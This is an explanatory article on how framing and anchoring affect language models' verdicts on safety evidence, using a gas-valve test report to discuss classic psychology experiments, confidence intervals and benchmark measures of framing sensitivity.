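# How Framing and Anchoring Affect Language Models' Judgements of Risk in Safety-Critical Systems

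## Framing, anchoring and the use of language models to judge safety

Suppose an engineer gives a language model the test report on an emergency shutdown valve, which has to close a gas line when the pressure climbs too high. The valve closed in 996 of 1,000 trials and stuck in the other 4. The engineer asks whether the valve should enter service and wants the model to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain". The report could give the test result as a 99.6% pass rate or a 0.4% failure rate. These figures are equivalent, but a reader may think better of the valve after seeing the pass rate.

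Psychologists call this a framing effect: a change in judgement caused by describing the same facts differently. Anchoring is a separate effect, in which a number seen before a judgement, called the anchor, pulls the judgement towards itself. Suppose the report opens with the remark that an older design failed in 5% of its trials. A reader who then estimates how often the new valve will fail in service may give a higher figure than a reader who never saw the 5%. Psychologists demonstrated both effects in people in the 1970s and 1980s. Jones and Steinhardt (2022) were among the first to use those experiments to test language models, in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*.

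### Safety-critical systems and assurance cases

A system is safety-critical if its failure can kill or injure people or seriously damage the environment. Aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and medical devices all contain such systems. To get a safety-critical system approved, its maker often has to give the regulator an assurance case, also called a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, describe the usual layout as a hierarchy, with one top claim, smaller claims that support it, and concrete evidence such as test results, simulations and formal reviews at the bottom. For the valve, the top claim might be that it is acceptably safe for use on this gas line. A supporting claim would be that it closes when it has to, and the 1,000 trials would be evidence for that.

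The safety case for an air traffic control system may run past 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. The developer prepares the case and checks it first. A certification authority then reviews it, and accepts it if it finds no major flaw in the reasoning and no major weakness in the evidence. Reviewing a case is slow and needs expertise, so Yu and colleagues tried using language models for part of it.

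The person who worded the results in those 500 pages usually works for the organization that wants the approval, which matters for framing. The wording should not affect the decision, because whether 4 failures in 1,000 demands is good enough depends on what the gas line requires. A plant that can tolerate one failure in 100 demands could accept the valve, but a plant that can tolerate only one in 1,000 could not. A reviewer who applies the same requirement but says "yes" to a 99.6% success rate and "no" to a 0.4% failure rate has based the decision on something other than the requirement.

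### How a language model gives a verdict

A model's prompt is the text it receives, which here would contain the instructions, the test report and the question. The model generates its answer one word or fragment at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next word or fragment, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Because the answer is sampled in this way, running the same prompt again may produce a different one.

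A setting called temperature controls how much the draw varies. Suppose that at temperature 1 the model gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40%. To apply a different temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. At a temperature of 0.5, the split becomes 69% to 31%. At temperatures close to zero, the draw produces "yes" almost every time.

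A language model's answer can differ between runs of the same prompt. Researchers call the frequency of these differences same-prompt variability, and it complicates every experiment on framing. These experiments compare matched pairs of prompts, which differ only in the presentation under test. If the pass-rate prompt yields "yes" and the failure-rate prompt yields "no" on one run each, the difference could easily be chance, so careful studies repeat each prompt. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) ran each version of their prompts 30 times under each condition, at temperature 1.0, and started a new conversation for every run.

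Models also differ in how much work they do before answering. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length first, while conversational models answer directly. Some models can do either, so the distinction depends partly on settings. For example, Chandramouli and Gernand switched off the thinking step of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash so that it would answer directly, like the other five models in their study. A model of either type is a model judge when people use it to score or rule on something, as in the valve example.

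### The experiments that established framing

The best-known demonstration of framing is in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes against it. One group of 152 students read that the first programme would certainly save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another 155 students read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of these students chose the first programme.

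Both programmes leave 200 survivors on average, so neither is better on that measure. Tversky and Kahneman used prospect theory, their account of how people value risky outcomes, to explain the drop of 50 percentage points between the groups. In this theory, people count an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and each further life gained or lost weighs a little less than the one before. As an illustration, suppose the weight is the square root of the number of lives. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth √200, about 14.1, and the gamble is worth a third of √600, about 8.2, so the certain option wins. Among losses, 400 certain deaths weigh √400, which is 20, and the gamble weighs two thirds of √600, about 16.3, so the gamble looks less bad. The word "saved" encourages people to count upwards from everybody dead, and "die" encourages them to count downwards from everybody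 alive.

In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) tried to replicate 13 psychological effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples. Ten replicated consistently, including the framing effect in the disease problem. The interpretation of that effect is less certain. In the original wording, the certain option mentions only survivors in one version and only deaths in the other. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, a study of 81 variants of the task, traces part of the effect to that mismatch.

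The result is also hard to apply to engineering because the disease problem uses chances of one in three and two in three, while safety equipment such as a shutdown valve fails far less often. Prospect theory holds that people give small probabilities too much weight. Tversky and Kahneman (1986) later noted in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* that the pattern of avoiding risk over gains and taking it over losses often breaks down when the probability of winning or losing is small. The disease problem therefore gives reason to expect that wording could affect judgements about equipment that rarely fails, but it is a poor guide to the direction of the effect.

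A study of lung cancer comes closer to the valve, because its participants read outcome statistics. McNeil, Pauker, Sox and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, recruited 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians. They asked everyone to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some people read how many patients lived, others how many died:

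| Of 100 patients | Survival wording | Mortality wording |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 90 live through the operation and recovery; 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five | 10 die in the operation or recovery; 32 are dead after one year and 66 after five |
| Radiation | All live through treatment; 77 are alive after one year and 22 after five | None die in treatment; 23 are dead after one year and 78 after five |

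In figures that Tversky and Kahneman reprinted in 1986, 18% of 247 people chose radiation under the survival wording and 44% of 336 chose it under the mortality wording. Their explanation is that people give more weight to cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to zero than to raising immediate survival from 90% to 100%. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians or statistically trained business students than among patients.

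McNeil and colleagues also found that surgery was more appealing when they named the treatments instead of leaving them unidentified, and when they gave life expectancy instead of the probabilities of being alive at set times. These changes differ in kind from the switch between living and dying. A treatment's name gives the reader new information, and life expectancy summarises the outcomes differently, so a change in people's choices in these cases does not show that they responded to wording alone.

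Of the participants in these early experiments, the physicians most resemble a professional reading a test report. But they were imagining themselves as patients, and nobody asked them to approve a device that other people would depend on.

### Three kinds of framing

By the late 1990s psychologists were using the word "framing" for several different experiments, and their results seemed to conflict. Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998), in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, argued that much of the conflict came from lumping together three things:

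- **Risky-choice framing** describes a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble in terms of what is saved or what is lost, as in the disease problem. It affects willingness to take a risk.
- **Attribute framing** describes one property by its good or its bad side. It affects how people rate the thing that has the property.
- **Goal framing** urges people to do something, such as wearing a seat belt, by stressing either the benefits of doing it or the costs of not doing it. It affects how persuasive the message is.

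Choosing whether to report a pass rate or a failure rate is attribute framing. The reviewer of the valve evaluates one property of one object, with no gamble to compare it against. A finding about the disease problem therefore does not automatically apply to a pass rate.

In attribute framing, people usually rate something more highly when a property is described by its good side. Sher and McKenzie give two examples in the reference entry *Framing Effects*. People rated beef more highly when the label read "75% lean" than when it read "25% fat", and they allocated more money to research and development teams when they saw the teams' success rates than when they saw the matching failure rates. The second example is fairly close to engineering, although the decision concerned a budget and put no lives at risk.

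Many researchers consider such shifts errors of reasoning, but McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*.

### Anchoring

In the classic anchoring experiment, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants first said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% in the group that saw it stop at 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the gap.

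Anchors can also come from a person's own unfinished arithmetic. In the same paper, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups apparently multiplied the first few terms and then adjusted upwards by far too little.

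The wheel experiment is a doubtful guide to the size of the anchoring effect. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 measured effects, finds a large average difference, about 0.8 standard deviations, between estimates made after high and low anchors. The effect is weaker or absent when the anchor is a random number, as it was on the wheel, or when people have an incentive to be accurate. The numbers in a safety report are rarely random, because they are targets, earlier failure rates or a previous reviewer's estimate. Readers should give some of them weight, which makes it harder to tell how much of their influence is a mistake.

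Tversky and Kahneman connected anchoring to safety, using a nuclear reactor as their example. A complex system can fail if any one of its essential components fails. If there are n such components, and each fails independently with probability p, the chance that the system fails is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 100 components that each have a 0.4% chance of failing, like the valve, the chance is about 33%. People who start from the small figure for one component and adjust too little will end up well below the true risk. The evidence for this warning was modest, since it came from experiments in which people bet on drawing coloured marbles and did not assess reactors. Most people preferred a single draw with a 50% chance of winning to a series of seven draws in which one success was enough, although the series had a 52% chance of winning.

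### Presentations that can vary in a safety report

A writer reporting on the valve could present the same evidence differently in six ways. The writer could give the number of trials the valve passed or the number it failed. If the plant has to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble, the writer could give the number of people saved or the number lost. A redesign that lowers the failure rate from 0.4% to 0.2% could be described in relative terms, as halving the risk, or in absolute terms, as lowering it by 0.2 percentage points. The writer could put an earlier number, such as the failure rate of an older valve, before the results or leave it out. The four failures could come first or last in the list of findings. Finally, the writer could add that a respected institute has full confidence in the valve, without saying what the institute tested.

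## When two descriptions contain the same evidence

A model that accepts the valve on its pass rate and rejects it on its failure rate seems to have made a mistake. The argument behind that impression has three premises:

1. The two descriptions carry the same evidence.
2. A verdict should depend only on the evidence.
3. The verdict changed when the description changed.

If all three are true, at least one of the verdicts is wrong, although the argument does not show which. The argument relies on the principle that describing an option in a different but equivalent way should not change anyone's judgement of it, which decision researchers call description invariance. Tversky and Kahneman were so sure of this principle that in 1986 they concluded that no theory of choice could both meet the standards of rationality and accurately describe how people behave.

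Researchers can count answers to establish that a verdict changed. They have more difficulty determining whether the descriptions contain the same evidence and whether only the evidence should affect the verdict.

### What 1,000 trials show about the valve

Suppose the gas line needs a valve that fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. This valve failed 4 times in 1,000 trials. A valve that only just met the target would fail once on average in that many trials, but bad luck could produce more failures. If the trials are independent and each has the same probability p of failure, the chance of exactly k failures in n trials is

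C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k trials out of n. With p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the chance is 36.8% for no failures, 36.8% for one, 18.4% for two and 6.1% for three. That leaves about 1.9% for four or more.

The same formula gives the exact 95% interval, which is the range of failure rates that fit the result reasonably well. It starts at the rate where 4 or more failures would have a 2.5% chance, and ends at the rate where 4 or fewer would have a 2.5% chance. For this valve it runs from about 0.11% to 1.02%. The target of 0.1% is just below this range, so the trials do not show that the valve meets the target, and they give some reason to think it doesn't. The calculation is the same whether the report counts passes or failures, so a model that says the trials show the valve meets the target is wrong under either wording.

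The percentage alone does not allow this calculation. "99.6% passed" is an accurate description of all three of these results:

| Trials | Failures | 95% interval for the failure rate | Chance of at least this many failures if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 | 0.01% to 2.2% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.11% to 1.02% | 1.9% |
| 10,000 | 40 | 0.29% to 0.54% | Less than one in a billion |

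A 99.6% pass rate could mean one failure in 250 trials, which is quite compatible with a valve that meets the target, or 40 in 10,000, which all but rules that out. An experiment that compares "99.6% passed" with "4 of 1,000 failed" therefore changes the evidence as well as the wording, because only the second description gives the number of trials. To test framing alone, either both prompts or neither must give the counts.

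A report of no failures is easy to misread. If each trial has a probability p of failure, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence, of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Ten trials without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%, and 1,000 with a rate of 0.3%, three times the target of 0.1%. The maker would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that the valve meets the target. A model could easily make the mistake of accepting the valve after 1,000, whether the result is worded as "100% passed" or "none failed". A framing experiment would miss this error because the model would give the same answer to both wordings.

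All these figures are reliable only if the trial conditions resemble those in service. If the maker tested the valve in a clean workshop but it will spend years in wet gas, the true failure rate could lie well outside the interval.

### Whether "200 will be saved" means exactly 200

Two descriptions can also differ in what readers take the numbers to mean. Mandel (2015) argues in *Communicating numeric quantities in context* that the two versions of the disease problem are equivalent only if "200 people will be saved" means exactly 200, but people often use a number as a minimum. For example, someone who says that a job needs two people would not usually object to a third. A reader who thinks the certain option will save at least 200 people in one version, and let at least 400 die in the other, has good reason to prefer it only in the first.

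In an experiment published in 2014, Mandel gave participants a problem much like the original, but with 600 people at risk in a war-torn region, and asked how they had understood the number. Of the participants, 64% answered "at least", 30% "exactly" and 6% "at most". The framing effect appeared only among those who had read the number as a minimum. When Mandel completed the certain option, so that it gave both the 200 people saved and the 400 not saved, the share who chose "at least" fell to 24%, and the wording no longer affected people's choices.

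Later evidence is less favourable to this explanation. Mandel had also tested the original disease problem with the word "exactly" added. With that wording, 59% of people chose the certain option in the "saved" version and 43% in the "die" version, compared with 58% and 26% under the original wording. However, each group had only about 38 people, and the reduction in the framing effect was not statistically significant. In *Exactly*, Simmons and Nelson (2013) repeated the test with about 98 people per group and found a strong framing effect despite the added word. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had already been using "exactly" in a classroom version. Among 250 students over two years, 63% chose the certain option in the "saved" version and 25% in the "die" version.

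DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested complete descriptions on 1,697 American adults, using scenarios about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. With the usual incomplete wording, people took the gamble in 23.8% of choices about gains and 47.5% of choices about losses. When both options were complete, they took it in 25.0% and 34.9%. Completing the descriptions therefore narrowed the gap from about 24 percentage points to about 10. Simple gambles over money also produce framing effects, and McKenzie and colleagues, who are otherwise sceptical that framing effects are errors, doubt that people read the sums in those gambles as "at least" amounts. Fisher (2020), in *Rationalising Framing Effects*, questions whether the "at least" reading would make people's choices rational even if it did explain them.

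The objection is partly right for engineering documents. In a data sheet, a promise of "99.6% reliability" may well mean at least 99.6%, whereas a test report that 996 of 1,000 trials passed is hard to read as a minimum. Even then, the other 4 trials may not all be failures, because the engineers may have stopped some early. A matched pair could avoid these problems by giving the numbers of passes and failures in both prompts and varying only their order or emphasis, though this is a weaker manipulation than most experiments use.

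### What a choice of wording reveals

"99.6% passed" and "0.4% failed" are logically equivalent if every trial either passed or failed, because each then follows from the other. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that logical equivalence is not enough to make a framing effect irrational. The descriptions must also be information equivalent, meaning that a reader can infer nothing relevant to their decision from which description the speaker used. People do not pick descriptions at random, so their wording can "leak" information about what they think or what they are comparing against.

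McKenzie and colleagues describe two of the experiments behind this idea. In the first, participants poured water from a full cup into an empty one until both held the same amount, then had to put either "a half-empty cup" or "a half-full cup" on the edge of the table. Those asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to choose the one that had started full. In the second, participants read about a very impressive or very unimpressive research team and then described its record to a manager. They were more likely to mention the number of successes if the team was strong. A favourable description is therefore some sign of a good team, which makes it more reasonable for people to give larger budgets to teams whose successes they read about.

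An experiment about basketball players shows how such inferences could produce a framing effect. People thought a player more valuable if he "made 40%" of his shots than if he "missed 60%". Others guessed a lower success rate for a typical player after reading the "made" version. A third group saw both percentages for the player, along with one of those guesses about typical performance. Those shown the lower guess rated him as more valuable, although everyone in the group had the same complete description of him. People who knew a lot about basketball showed a much smaller framing effect, presumably because they already knew what was typical, but they were as susceptible as anyone to the framing of a medical treatment.

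Like the basketball fans who knew the game, a reviewer who knows that the valve's limit is one failure in 1,000 demands has no need to guess from the wording whether 0.4% is a lot. Information leakage is therefore a better defence of a model that has no requirement to judge the valve against than of one that has both the requirement and the counts. It is also a poor defence in problems like the disease problem, where both options are worded as "saved" or both as "die". McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established why a speaker's choice of "saved" should favour the certain option over the gamble.

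Readers can infer less from a writer's choice of description when most writers would make the same choice. Pander Maat, Staal and Holleman (2021), in *The Framing Preference for Large and Increasing Components*, showed Dutch speakers tables of results for two years, such as the shares of driving-school pupils who passed and failed. When asked to describe the latest year, participants strongly preferred the larger share, whether it had risen or fallen. They leaned more towards whichever share had grown when asked to describe the change. By that pattern, "99.6% passed" is the ordinary way to describe the valve's result and reveals little about the supplier's opinion. However, the smaller share in these experiments was never below 20%, and safety engineers often use failure rates by convention.

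### Whether to treat a supplier's wording as evidence

If wording can reveal what a supplier believes, it is part of the evidence, so a model might be able to take it into account without breaking the rule that only evidence should affect the verdict. Its weight should depend on how differently confident and doubtful suppliers write. Suppose confident suppliers report pass rates 90% of the time and doubtful suppliers 80% of the time. A reader who thought a supplier was equally likely to be confident or doubtful should, on seeing a pass rate, raise the probability of "confident" from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. That is a small change, and the supplier's state of mind is only indirectly relevant to the valve.

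Giving weight to the supplier's wording is also partly double counting, because the supplier's confidence probably rests on the same 1,000 trials that the reviewer has already read about. The wording adds information only if the supplier knows something that isn't in the report, for example about problems during manufacture.

Suppliers also want approval, which makes their choice of words less trustworthy than a friend's. In *From preference shifts to information leaks*, Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025) ran six experiments with 1,211 people. The framing effect was consistently smaller when the speaker and listener were competing than when they were cooperating, so people apparently gave less weight to the wording when they had reason to distrust it. Making the speaker seem less free to choose the wording reduced the effect only in some cases. A supplier and a safety reviewer are not exactly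 competitors, but if favourable wording made the reviewer more lenient, every supplier would have a reason to use it. The reviewer could then no longer use the wording to tell good valves from bad ones, because all suppliers would describe their valves favourably.

A reviewer can still respond sensibly to a description's wording by asking for information it leaves out. If the report gives a 99.6% pass rate but omits the number of trials, "uncertain" is a reasonable verdict until the supplier provides that number. The reason for the verdict is the missing evidence, so the reviewer should give it just as readily if the report gives a 0.4% failure rate with the same omission.

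In framing experiments, researchers choose the wording, so it doesn't reveal what any supplier believes. Usually nothing in the materials indicates this to the model or to human participants. A changed verdict could therefore come from an inference about the author or from the word "failed" itself. Researchers could separate these explanations by telling the model that a fixed template produced the sentence. If the verdict still changed, it would be hard to attribute the change to an inference about the author, provided the model treated the statement about the template as true.

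### When more than one verdict is defensible

McKenzie and colleagues point out that description invariance also assumes complete preferences, meaning that for any two options a person either prefers one or values them exactly equally. Real preferences are often vaguer. Someone may value a hat at between $10 and $20 without having a more exact figure in mind. If the hat is priced at $15, buying it and leaving it are both reasonable, even if the wording of the label determines which one the person chooses.

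Safety judgements can be vague in the same way. If a plant's owner has decided only that the highest acceptable failure rate is between 0.1% and 1%, the owner has not decided whether a valve that fails 0.4% of the time is acceptable. The standard is at least as vague for a model whose prompt states no requirement, so a change in its verdict does not prove that either answer was wrong.

A numerical requirement removes most of this freedom, but the reviewer must also know how much confidence to demand. If a plant can tolerate one failure in 100 demands, a reviewer who wants the valve's whole 95% interval below 1% would withhold approval, because the interval ends at 1.02%. A reviewer who cares only about the upper end, and allows a 5% chance of error there, would calculate an upper limit of about 0.91% and accept the valve. Until someone chooses between these rules, "yes" and "uncertain" are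 both defensible for this plant. For the plant with a limit of 1 in 1,000, neither rule permits a "yes".

Kahneman and Tversky believed that people who show framing effects would rather be consistent. McKenzie and colleagues tested this by asking people to rate ground beef under two labels, "85% lean" and "15% fat", and 45% gave different ratings. The researchers then showed participants the two descriptions side by side and explained that only the wording differed, but just 15% of participants changed any rating. In another experiment, slightly more than half thought a patient should be influenced by whether a doctor mentioned the cure rate or the failure rate.

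A safety authority has less freedom than a shopper to decide how consistent to be. Two suppliers with identical results and requirements should get the same decision, even if the authority could have defended either decision on its own. Inconsistent choices can also add up to a worse outcome. McKenzie and colleagues cite an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky in which people's choices in a gain problem and a loss problem combined into a worse gamble than the opposite pair of choices would have produced. They doubt that such cases are common in ordinary life. But a model that reviews thousands of reports under one policy has far more opportunities to make inconsistent decisions than a shopper does.

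### How to measure framing sensitivity

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) defines three measures that apply directly to the valve. Each compares the model's response to favourable wording, such as a pass rate, with its response to unfavourable wording, such as a failure rate.

- **Category change** is 1 if the two verdicts differ and 0 if they match. Averaging over many matched pairs gives a rate.
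- **Direct reversal** is 1 only if one verdict is "yes" and the other is "no".
- **Signed risk shift** is the model's risk score under the unfavourable wording minus its score under the favourable wording. Zhang and colleagues use scores from 1 to 5, so a shift of +0.5 means that the option seemed half a point riskier under the unfavourable wording.

A change from "yes" to "uncertain" can matter as much in practice as a direct reversal from "yes" to "no", because a valve that gets "uncertain" stays out of service. The average signed shift can be zero even when the wording affected every score, for example if half the pairs move up by one point and half move down by one.

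Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, use a measure called frame consistency for choices between two options. They run each prompt 10 times at temperature 1 and record p, the share of valid answers that pick a chosen reference option. Frame consistency is then

1 − (1/|X|) × Σ |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

where the sum runs over the situations tested and |X| is their number. A score of 1 means that the model picked the reference option under the gain wording exactly as often as it picked the other option under the loss wording. The formula therefore suits problems in which a consistent chooser should switch options between the two versions. For the valve, a consistent reviewer should give the same answer to both, so the term 1 − p(loss) would become p(loss).

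Same-prompt variability alone can produce a high rate of category change. If a model answers "yes" 10% of the time, "uncertain" 60% and "no" 30%, whichever wording it is given, two separate runs match with probability 0.1² + 0.6² + 0.3², or 46%. A researcher who ran each prompt once would record a category change in 54% of pairs and a direct reversal in 6%, even though framing had no effect. Random variation also lowers measured frame consistency. A model that chooses between two options with equal probability under either wording should score 1, but its expected score is only about 0.82 with 10 runs per prompt and about 0.92 with 50.

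The remedy is to measure how often answers to the same prompt disagree and compare this with disagreement between the two wordings. Suppose the model gives verdict k with probability pₖ under one wording and qₖ under the other. Two runs with different wordings disagree with probability 1 − Σpₖqₖ. Subtracting the average disagreement between two runs of the same wording leaves

½ Σ (pₖ − qₖ)²

which is zero only if the wording makes no difference to the probabilities. Zhang and colleagues made this kind of comparison with three runs per prompt, and found disagreement of 34.32% between wordings and 7.12% within them.

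Because the formula squares the differences, the excess can look small when the effect is large. Suppose the pass-rate report yields 50% "yes", 40% "uncertain" and 10% "no", and the failure-rate report yields 20%, 40% and 40%. The wording has moved 30% of the verdicts from "yes" to "no". Yet two answers disagree 70% of the time when the wordings differ and 61% of the time when the wording is the same, an excess of only 9 percentage points. Studies should therefore report the share of each verdict under each wording as well as the rate of disagreement. Random variations tend to cancel when the signed risk shift is averaged, but researchers still need repeated runs to judge whether a small shift could be chance.

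None of these measures shows whether a verdict is right. If the limit is 1 in 1,000, a model that accepts the valve under both wordings is consistent but wrong both times. Most of the scenarios in Zhang and colleagues have no agreed correct answer, so the researchers could measure only consistency. A test report that includes the counts, the requirement and the level of confidence has a correct answer, so researchers who use such reports can count wrong verdicts as well as changed ones.

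## Pass rates, failure rates and the wording of the question

The wording of a safety review can vary in both the description of the evidence and the question. A supplier can report that 99.6% of trials passed or that 0.4% failed, and the engineer who gives the report to a model can ask whether the valve is safe or whether it is unsafe. Researchers need to test the two effects separately, because a model could weigh the evidence identically under both descriptions and still tend to answer "no" to any question.

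### The same odds described as success or failure

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark to test the effect of how evidence is worded. They had GPT-5 draft 288 situations in which someone faces an important decision, then screened and revised them by hand to get 240, divided equally among healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal or consumer matters. In one, the user is thinking of putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance that this will turn out well, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that it will not. A third version, intended as neutral, gives the "estimated probability of a positive outcome". Each situation appeared in all three versions with success probabilities of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, making 2,880 prompts. Seven models answered each prompt separately, at temperature 0, with a recommendation of "yes", "no"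 or "uncertain" and a risk score from 1 to 5.

The models gave valid answers to all three versions in 6,644 cases, where a case is one model's response to one situation at one probability. The recommendation differed between the gain and loss versions in 2,153 cases (32.4%). Only 42 cases (0.63%) were direct reversals between "yes" and "no". The other 2,111 changes (98.1%) involved "uncertain". In 1,982 of these, the gain version got the more favourable answer. The model said "uncertain" to the gain version and "no" to the loss version in 1,301 cases, and "yes" to the gain version and "uncertain" to the loss version in 681. The loss version got the more favourable answer in the remaining 129.

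| Model | Category change | Direct reversal | Average risk shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 1.98% | 0.729 |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.47% | 0.282 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.21% | 0.143 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.21% | 0.448 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.43% | 0.069 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.00% | 0.195 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.11% | 0.115 |

GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, raises the average. The other six models changed category in about 27% of cases. More capable models were not always steadier, since GPT-5 changed its recommendation more often than GPT-4.1-mini did. Models with smaller risk shifts did not always give more stable recommendations either. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a much smaller shift than GPT-4.1-mini but changed category slightly more often.

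Across all the models, the loss wording raised the risk score by 0.285 points on average. The shift shrank as success became more likely, from 0.535 points at a 20% chance of success to 0.287 at 40%, 0.209 at 60% and 0.109 at 80%.

The models assigned these scores to their own advice, so Zhang and colleagues checked whether human readers would see the same difference. Three people with computer-science backgrounds rated 140 pairs of responses without knowing which model or wording had produced them. They used a five-point scale to rate how risky the action was according to each response. The average was 3.24 for the gain version and 3.51 for the loss version, a difference of 0.27, which is close to the shift in the models' own scores. The raters also found the responses to the loss version more directive (3.55 against 3.23), but not significantly more certain in tone. The raters agreed only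 moderately with one another, so the averages are more trustworthy than any single rating.

Chance explains little of the effect. When Zhang and colleagues repeated 32 of the situations on three models, answers to different wordings disagreed nearly five times as often as repeated answers to the same wording. Those runs used conversational rewrites of the prompts, which changed the category in 34.2% of pairs, compared with 36.8% for the original templates, so the effect doesn't depend on one stilted sentence pattern. The rates for individual models were less stable. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 14.1% with the conversational prompts, less than half its rate in the full benchmark, although the smaller set of situations may account for some of the drop.

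In these prompts, unlike in a test report, the person describing the odds will also live with the result. If they mention the chance of failure, they may be worried about it, which gives an adviser some reason for caution. A supplier's choice of wording gives a safety reviewer much less reason for caution.

### What a changed verdict does to an approval

Both "uncertain" and "no" keep the valve out of service, but they usually lead to different next steps. The supplier can run more trials or an engineer can look at the report after an "uncertain", whereas a "no" may force the supplier to redesign or withdraw the valve. If the failure wording caused the "no", the supplier may have to do this even though the valve is adequate. A poor valve that deserves a "no" could also get an "uncertain" because its supplier reported the pass rate, and so remain under consideration.

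The number of changes that matter depends on how a plant uses the model's verdict. If the plant installs equipment only after a "yes", the wording affects approval only when it changes the verdict to or from "yes". Those changes include the 681 moves between "yes" and "uncertain", the 42 direct reversals, and anywhere from none to all of the 129 changes that favoured the loss wording. Together they make up between 10.9% and 12.8% of all cases in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. If the plant instead uses the model as a first filter, rejecting equipment after a "no" and sending everything else to an engineer, the changes that matter are those to or from "no", which make up between 20.2% and 22.2% of cases.

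Under either rule, wording would change the outcome less often than the 32.4% rate of category change suggests, but at least 17 times as often as the 0.63% rate of direct reversal. These figures come from decisions about savings, treatments and careers, so although they show how to convert a study's results into approvals and rejections, they don't predict how often wording would change a decision about valves.

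### Survival figures and client retention

Earlier evidence came from medicine, where Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence*, tested GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro for ten biases known from research on doctors. *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) reports that Wang and Redelmeier told the models to answer as 500 different clinicians, who varied in specialty, experience, gender and location. GPT-4 recommended surgery for lung cancer in 75% of responses when given survival figures and 12% when given mortality figures. Petrova compares this gap of 63 percentage points with a 34-point gap in earlier research on physicians. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no framing effect in the same scenario.

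The 63-point gap comes from one lung cancer case, which all 500 clinicians read, and their invented characteristics made little difference to the answers. The experiment therefore shows how GPT-4 responded to one pair of texts, but not how often wording would change its advice across many patients. The lung cancer problem is also famous, so GPT-4 may have seen discussions of it during training. Both models are now old, and the result is mainly useful as an early sign that two models could respond quite differently to the same pair of texts.

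*Managing LLM Bias in Investing* (2026), a report from CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, describes a later and broader test of nine OpenAI models on ten investment scenarios, with 900 prompts for each model. One scenario presented the same annual figures as either 77% client retention or 23% churn (the share of clients who left), according to EconoTimes' *CFA Study Finds Prompt Framing Alters Some AI Investment Scores* (2026). Both terms are common in the industry, as pass rates and failure rates are in engineering, so neither version would look odd to a professional.

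Framing had its strongest and most consistent effects on judgements of client retention and drawdown (the fall in an investment's value from its peak). Credit defaults and stress tests, which are arguably closer to engineering because they concern failure and performance under extreme conditions, were not among the scenarios where framing mattered most. The size of the effect seems to depend on the quantity being judged, even within one industry, and the study covers only one developer's models. The effect found for client retention may therefore not be the same for valve failures.

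### "Is it safe?" and "Is it unsafe?"

If a valve is either safe enough or not, "Is it safe?" and "Is it unsafe?" should get opposite answers. A model can fail this test by favouring one answer. People tend to agree with whatever a question asserts, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias. Braun's *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested language models for this bias with more than 37,975 variations of questions and found that they leaned towards "no" in English. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models were strongly inclined to "yes" and others to "no".

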